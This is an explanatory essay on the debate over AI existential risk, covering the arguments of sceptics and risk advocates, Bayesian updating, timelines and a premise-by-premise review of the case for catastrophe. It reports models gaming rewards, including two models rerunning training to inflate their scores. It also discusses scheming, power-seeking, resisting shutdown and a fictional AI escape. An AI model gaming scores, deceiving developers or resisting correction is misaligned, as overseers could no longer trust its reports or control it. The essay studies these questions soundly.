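# How sceptics and risk advocates argue about AI catastrophe, and why people change sides

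## The two camps and what they disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Well-informed people disagree unusually widely about how likely this is. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger, the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the doubtful ones put it at 0.12%.

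Risk advocates hold that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, and they argue for acting on it. Sceptics hold that the arguments for catastrophe fail, or support only a very small probability. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults for the two sides.

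The founders of the field are themselves split. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and Bengio began campaigning the same year (Alexander, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta and has since founded a company, disagrees with both. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that fears of extinction are wrong and are already harming teenagers' mental health.

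The loudest quarrel of autumn 2026 was between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker has doubted such stories in print since 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he cites Alexander's odds of human extinction by AI as between one in five and one in three. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stands by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

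### Several positions on each side

Risk advocates give widely different probabilities of AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and became the lead author of *AI 2027*, puts the probability at about 80%, according to Alexander. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend), says more than 10%.

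These people are answering different questions, though. Hubinger means the death of all humans within ten years, while Amodei means a "catastrophic outcome", which could be much less severe. Accounts of one person's estimate can also differ. Hinton's 2023 estimate is about 10% in one account and 10% to 50% in another. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

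Risk advocates also disagree about how to behave. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger but kept his job.

Sceptics have even less in common. Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He therefore rejects the picture of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument needs only the everyday sense of "more intelligent". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent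 than GPT-3, some later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities rise together across AI models, much as they do across people and across animal species. This seems to answer half of Pinker's point. It makes it hard to deny that machines can surpass people at a great many tasks, but it leaves open how far a mind can get without running experiments.

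LeCun's doubts are about how superintelligence would be reached, and how soon. He regards large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as essentially a dead end because planning requires a model of how actions change the world, Brown University (2026) reported in April. At a summit in India, he was also unconvinced that superintelligence is close, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Since then, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Proofs require little knowledge of the physical world, so LeCun can keep his claim about planning, but "dead end" now needs a narrower reading than it did in the spring.

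The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object mainly to the expected speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still count as normal. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment that AI spreads slowly and often assists workers without replacing them, citing the lasting demand for radiologists. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, rejects nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will be slow to spread, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them.

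Other sceptics accept that AI could have the capability to cause a catastrophe but question whether it would have a motive. One question Shermer (2026) discusses with Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* is whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Hinton's answer is that nobody has to build in such a desire. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his argument that an AI system pursuing whatever goal people give it may derive subgoals, and that getting rid of people could be one of them.

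Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts a still later step in the argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He does not think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. His objection has force against claims about extinction but less against claims about a permanent loss of control, which would not require killing everyone.

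Some people reject the numbers altogether. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% has no basis in science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview that he is not predicting anything and only wants people to grasp that something very grave could really happen. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) carried his reply in Chinese. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", as quoted in Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). But if nobody can estimate the risk, 0.12% is no better supported than 20%, so this objection gives no reason for calm. LeCun considers every guess wild, yet he makes one himself when he says that AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

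So refuting one sceptic's argument may not refute another's. A reader who comes to believe in superintelligence, for example, no longer agrees with Pinker but still agrees with Marcus.

Much of the argument about catastrophe is about how capable AI will become, and how soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) sets out what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" in three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, so that progress feeds on itself. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. The third is that the world will then change radically and quickly, perhaps by a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Williams sympathises with what he calls responsible sceptics, who accept the direction of these claims but dispute the speed and scale.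 None of the three claims is about harm, so someone could accept them all and expect a golden age, or reject them all and still fear a catastrophe in 2080.

### Valid, sound, well supported, persuasive

Four words for praising an argument are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on keeping them apart.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The argument "No computer program can hurt anybody; every chatbot is a computer program; so no chatbot can hurt anybody" is valid, but its first premise is false, because ransomware is a computer program and has hurt people by making hospitals lose their records.

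A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. For example, any system that earns a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad can solve problems that most people can't. An AI system earned such a score in July 2025. Therefore, at least one AI system can solve problems that most people can't.

Arguments about the future rarely have premises that anyone can check in this way. Usually we can ask only that they be well supported, meaning that the evidence gives good reason to accept the premises and the premises make the conclusion likely. For example, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, so next year's systems will probably complete longer tasks than this year's. Even if the trend stopped tomorrow, that inference would still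 have been well supported when it was made.

How well supported an argument is depends on what people know at the time, but whether it is sound does not. In 2022 a group of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record on short-range questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of that Olympiad score by 2025. They may well have reasoned sensibly from what anyone knew then, and a sound argument for the opposite conclusion could easily have failed to persuade any of them.

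Hinton says that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, you would not get in. Listeners find this compelling, and they are right to if the chance of AI catastrophe is about 10%. Huang disputes that estimate, and the analogy provides no evidence for it.

Pinker had this difference in mind when he declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate with an audience vote. He said such events reward zingers and their results depend on who happens to be in the audience. His side had won the only one he had taken part in, about whether humanity's best days lie ahead, but he did not find it edifying. Alexander conceded that stage debates are bad for finding the truth, but he had wanted one to make Pinker answer for his own words.

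### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The informal name for someone's credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe is p(doom). Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are convenient because they make the rule for changing one's mind very short. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister:

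posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees that her lawn is wet. Her lawn is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because of dew and a sprinkler, after 15% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, or 6. Multiplying her odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, and her credence in rain rises to 60%. Her neighbour had seen a confident forecast of clear skies and started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The same evidence raises his odds to 6 to 99, a little under 6%, so the two still disagree even though neither has made a mistake.

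Two people can therefore disagree about AI because they read the evidence differently, or because they started far apart. One of the reasons for doubt that Williams reviews concerns only the starting point: crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history deserves a low prior. Moving from the doubtful forecasters' 0.12% to the worried experts' 20% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. Three independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the wet lawn, would be enough, because their ratios multiply to 216, but evidence about AI is seldom independent.

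### Timelines, risk and policy

People in this debate change their minds about at least three things: when powerful AI will arrive (their timelines), how dangerous it will be, and what to do about it. Reports often present a change of mind about one as a change of mind about another.

Kokotajlo is the clearest case. In January 2026, newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast for AI catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described him as rolling back his timeline for "AI doom". He had actually changed his estimate of when AI would write software on its own and so speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in this coverage. For example, the Washington Post compared the group's old mode, the single most likely year,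 with Kokotajlo's new median, the date by which he thinks the chance reaches 50%. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the mode, so the comparison exaggerates the delay.

Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In 2018 his median was 2070, and from late 2022 to early 2025 it was mostly 2027. Three months after the headlines, he moved it about a year and a half earlier because AI coding had improved faster than he expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A later update from the AI Futures Project (2026) brought the group's dates slightly closer again. None of these changes in date shows that Kokotajlo thinks AI is more or less dangerous than before.

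A person's risk estimate can also change because their timeline changes, even if their view of the danger stays the same. The probability they give to catastrophe by some date is roughly the probability that powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that it ends in catastrophe if it does arrive. If the second stays at 50% while the first rises from 10% to 40%, the product rises from 5% to 20%. This may be part of what happened with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021. He once put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50/50. In September 2026 he said that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A shorter timeline alone could explain why the newer statement sounds more alarmed.

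Bengio, by contrast, changed his view of the danger but not of the dates. In January 2026 he said that his own new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). The change was not large enough to move him from one camp to the other. By November he was warning that society is not ready (CBS News, 2026, *We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). The two statements are reasonably consistent, since a remedy protects nobody until companies use it.

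People can change their views on policy without changing their beliefs about risk. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, but he published his essay calling on the industry to "pace" the frontier in September 2026. Many sceptical arguments are also about policy. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three sceptical arguments, including the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Marcus likewise charges that such talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. Both complaints could be right even if the probability of catastrophe were 20%.

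People who disagree about the risk can want much the same laws. Robbins scored the exchange between Alexander and Pinker in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, and reads both men as saying that AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned.

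## The argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

People who want the same laws can still disagree about almost every step of the argument for catastrophe. The argument comes in many versions, and most of them fit six premises:

1. AI will greatly exceed human ability.
2. This may happen fast, because AI will do the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement).
3. AI systems trained by present methods may acquire goals that nobody intended.
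4. Many goals give a system reason to gain power and to resist correction.
5. Such systems could defeat human opposition.
6. Society will not respond in time.

Two of the premises say only that something may happen, so the six together support a substantial chance of catastrophe, not a certainty.

### Two versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, are much closer to certain. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everybody on Earth will die. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as it is easier to predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur than to predict the moves it will play.

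The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is more cautious. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he gave each step a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

His own argument has six steps. First, it will become possible to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. Fourth,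 some of these power-seeking systems will be used and will do over a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence, a sudden leap in ability, a single AI that rules the world, or even any deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does require superintelligence, but their thesis begins with "if", so it would stand even if the technology took a century to arrive. Neither argument strictly depends on premise 2, the claim about speed, which has had most of the attention this autumn. Speed still matters because it leaves people less time to notice and fix whatever goes wrong.

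### Greater than human

The human brain is not an obvious upper limit on ability. Carlsmith points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, but this does little to weaken the argument. Carlsmith says that houses are good or bad in many different ways, but a mansion can still be better than a shack.

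Alexander adds that Pinker has predicted AI progress poorly. In 2022 chatbots struggled with questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander says that Pinker guessed larger models would keep failing at such questions, and that GPT-4 then answered them easily. He also says that an OpenAI model has recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids. One sceptic's wrong guesses are a good reason not to base an argument on the current model's mistakes, though they don't prove that AI will surpass people at everything.

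METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. By that measure, the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving along the same kind of curve, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

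Models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

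In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base an objection on this kind of unevenness. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think the world's unpredictability limits performance at these tasks, and that greater intelligence can't remove that limit. If they are right, AI could surpass everyone at mathematics and still lack some of the skills it would need to take over. A risk advocate can answer that engineering, research and hacking also bring power, and that these are close to the tasks on which machines are improving fastest. On present evidence, premise 1 is very likely true for work with checkable answers, but nobody knows how far it will hold for other work.

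### How fast

The mathematician I. J. Good stated the classic version of premise 2 in the 1960s. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that for AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, its intelligence would have to grow far more than anyone has good reason to expect. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Advocates usually have faster growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

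Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that most of the evidence points against it. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of the work can go as fast as you like and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and the transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

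Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

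How much do diminishing returns slow things down, though? Bostrom puts the matter in a formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Thorstad shows that recalcitrance tends to rise. But once AI does the research, optimization power rises as well, and the outcome depends on which rises faster.

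Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Each then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that a little under 7, and even an endless series of doublings would take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 48 months. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before, the times lengthen to 12, 15 and almost 19 months, and there is no explosion.

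Thorstad's own example of computer chips is consistent with this. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years because the industry kept adding labour and capital. Human researchers are slow to train and expensive to hire, but a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its computers allow. Bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually end the process, but a tenfold speed-up, the cap in Thorstad's example, would still mean ten years of AI research in one year.

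His point about linear gains is weaker than it looks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for heat on the Celsius scale. Without such a scale, it is hard to say whether AI is "improving exponentially". In chess, for example, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

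METR spent several months investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that, unless the industry deliberately slows down, by the end of 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

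Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at roughly twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic says it may meet the threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says she thinks it already has.

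Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Thorstad's complaint about Turing also applies to a doubled pace in one year, since it is a single point on a curve. But this point is much more relevant, because it comes from the process that premise 2 describes.

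A test by the research group Epoch AI gave a less dramatic result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method and gave each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reworking older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method during training, and they still fell short of it.

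The two findings are compatible. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's pace without having any original ideas. Full recursive self-improvement also needs original ideas, or so much trial and error that ideas matter less. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own development, but that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

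### Goals nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals into it, and they learn how it turned out only after training. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown, not crafted. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and it produced a species that likes sweetness for its own sake and invented calorie-free sweeteners.

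Carlsmith distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward a proxy, something that usually but not always accompanies what they want. One system, rewarded for hitting blocks rather than for finishing a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings of how well it grasped objects, learned to place its hand so that it only looked to the rater as if it was grasping them. Second, even if developers could measure good behaviour perfectly, a system might acquire some other goal that produces good behaviour in training but not when circumstances change, much as a taste for sweetness once led people to nourishing food and now often leads them to junk food.

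He calls a system misaligned only if it is good at doing something its designers did not want, like an employee who steals from the company. A system that tries to make its owner money on the stock market but picks the wrong shares is incompetent, like an employee who gives a bad presentation.

Owen and Bye's experiment produced a small case of this. When the two models failed to improve on the baseline, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Both models recognised that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way the models were trying to raise the score rather than make the discovery it was supposed to measure.

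A popular argument for premise 3 is based on the number of goals a system could have. Its developers intend only a few of these, but many others would also produce good behaviour in training, because a system with almost any long-range goal has a reason to behave well until its developers release it. So training will probably produce a goal the developers didn't intend.

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that it would also prove that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, can't learn anything general. Suppose a network has to sort 1,024 pictures into two classes and trains on half of them. There are 2^512 ways to label the other half, a number with 155 digits. All of them fit the training pictures, but only one is entirely right. The same reasoning implies that the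 network will do no better on new pictures than a coin toss. Real networks do well on new pictures, so training does not pick at random from everything that fits.

Defenders of the argument can reply that they never meant to count every possibility equally, and that each should be weighted by how easily training would find it. That is a fair correction, but the argument then rests entirely on claims about what training tends to find, and counting the possibilities adds nothing. Carlsmith used a deliberately loose version of the argument in a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). There he estimated a chance of about 25% that ordinary training turns a sufficiently sophisticated, goal-directed system into a deceiver of this kind.

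Risk advocates often say that human values are so complicated that a system which learned them slightly wrong would produce a worthless future. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replies that human faces are complicated too, and AI systems learn to draw them without leaving out essential features such as noses. Franzen, a journalist, goes further and argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it.

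Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand very well what people want. He sees the difficulty as making them pursue it for its own sake, which understanding doesn't guarantee, since a confidence trickster also understands what his victims want. This reply works against both Franzen and Grace, but less well against Grace, because training rewards a system for acting on what it has learned as well as for knowing it.

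Anthropic's researchers have tested how far good behaviour spreads beyond the cases a model trains on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test put the models in the dilemmas themselves, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

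That counts against the view that training can only teach a system to pass the test. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Together, these results support a weak form of premise 3. Present methods leave systems with behaviour that nobody intended, and developers cannot reliably predict where it will appear. The results do not show that a system ends up with one coherent goal of its own, which it hides and pursues for years. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on something close to that, and so far the evidence for it comes mostly from analogies and from reasoning about what training should favour.

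### Reasons to seek power

Premise 4 is called instrumental convergence, and Hinton's point about subgoals is one version of it. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and acquires money, computers and influence. So systems with very different goals would converge on similar means.

Simple arithmetic shows the idea's appeal. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a formal argument of this type in 2019. But nobody draws an AI system's goals at random, so the argument has the same weakness that Belrose and Pope found in counting arguments.

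Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, not for controlling objects. The hiders still learned to lock the blocks in place as barricades, and then to seize the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb over. As Carlsmith notes, OpenAI did nothing to discourage the players from controlling objects, and a company training an assistant certainly would.

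In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which Carlsmith quotes, Pinker denies that intelligent agents must "turn into ruthless conquistadors". He jokes that we know of one highly advanced form of intelligence without this defect: "They're called women." He argues that people want power because of how they evolved, and that AI systems have a different history.

Carlsmith answers that the argument rests on power being useful, which anything that plans well can see, and not on the idea that AI will seek power because humans do. Most people don't spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort is large and the chance of success is small, but most would cross the road to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint also depends partly on having roughly equal abilities, on laws, and on moral rules they care about for their own sake. A very capable system with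 the wrong goals might not be restrained by any of these.

An AI system may not seek power even when power would be useful to it, because it may never consider some of the plans that would serve it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town over another, but never considers breaking into more computers to do so. Training might produce habits like that, since developers will punish any grab for power they see. But he thinks building a system that understands power perfectly well and always ignores it would be a "delicate dance". He also says this premise is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

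Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive of the idea. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he told Lehmann (2026) that the public fears AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up to wipe out humanity, which he called "complete and absolute nonsense". He may be right about what much of the public imagines, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't involve AI systems coming alive or resenting people. A system could resist being switched off simply because it couldn't then finish its task. Kaplan does treat AI agents, which act on their own, as more dangerous than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

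### Whether people could stop it

The argument also requires that an AI seeking power would succeed in getting it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this might happen with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developers, gathers money and computing power, and eventually releases an engineered plague. They don't offer the story as a forecast. They expect humanity to lose but, as with the chess program, can't say how.

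But chess is a small world with fixed rules, and a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. Carlsmith takes the obstacles more seriously. An AI that wanted more computing power would have to steal, rent or build it, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. The AI would also have to beat whatever computer security exists by then. Some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. And a system that outperforms any single person might still lose to a large organisation of people with good tools.

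He even points out a problem with one of his own side's favourite analogies, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace makes the related point that human power comes largely from cooperation and accumulated knowledge, not individual intelligence. She adds that the whole argument for catastrophe seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, yet have not destroyed humanity. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them, whereas a company with no people in it would have neither restraint.

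Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power instead of intelligence. They argue that people decide how much power to give an AI system, and can keep it small by limiting what systems may do and checking what they have done. In reply, Carlsmith imagines a breed of chimpanzee more intelligent than any human, which scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. When the next pandemic comes, somebody will ask for their help, and those who refuse it will fall behind those who accept. On this account, an AI need not seize much power, because people would gradually hand it over.

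Franzen hopes that other AIs, equally powerful and loyal to humans, would help people fight back. This is probably the best objection to premise 5, and Carlsmith accepts that such help could make a large difference. But it works only if the defending AIs are trustworthy. If every company uses similar training methods, the same flaw could appear in all the leading systems at once, including the defenders. The objection therefore depends on whether premise 3 holds.

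### Whether society responds in time

Sceptics often say that danger would become apparent early, while AI was still weak enough to control. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots, and he expects some. He says everyone should get very worried if an AI lied to its developers or tried to break out of a test environment. But he gives three reasons why warning shots might not be enough.

Warning signs may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Developers may notice a problem but fail to fix it. If they punish a system for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. The warnings may also stop while the problem remains, because a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. And some companies or governments may ignore the warnings, for profit or to keep up with a rival. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists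 first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions continued.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problem is harder still because engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but the safeguards have to work once it is strong enough, and nobody gets a second attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which no mechanic can reach if something breaks. The comparison is apt if AI becomes that strong suddenly. If ability rises gradually and many systems of similar strength are in use, people have some chance to learn from each generation before the next.

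Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual version. They argue that organisations are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives regulators and engineers years to adapt. They also want society to build defences outside the AI systems, for example by making important computer networks harder to attack. Carlsmith concedes part of this, noting that regulation and legal liability have kept the fiercely competitive drug industry from a race to the bottom on safety.

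But the METR investigation points to a gap in the argument from slow adoption. AI companies can use their own models for research before hospitals and banks adopt them. If dangerous abilities appear first inside a laboratory, society may have little experience of them when they arrive, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

Public opinion can change quickly. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, a survey by Blue Rose Research found that 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. One commentator described the data as a year's worth of changing attitudes in a week. Franzen, who reports the figures, notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that critics accuse it of asking leading questions. President Trump and the Speaker of the House dismissed the warnings. Premise 6 is a prediction about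 politics, so facts about how neural networks work can't settle it.

### Where most of the disagreement lies

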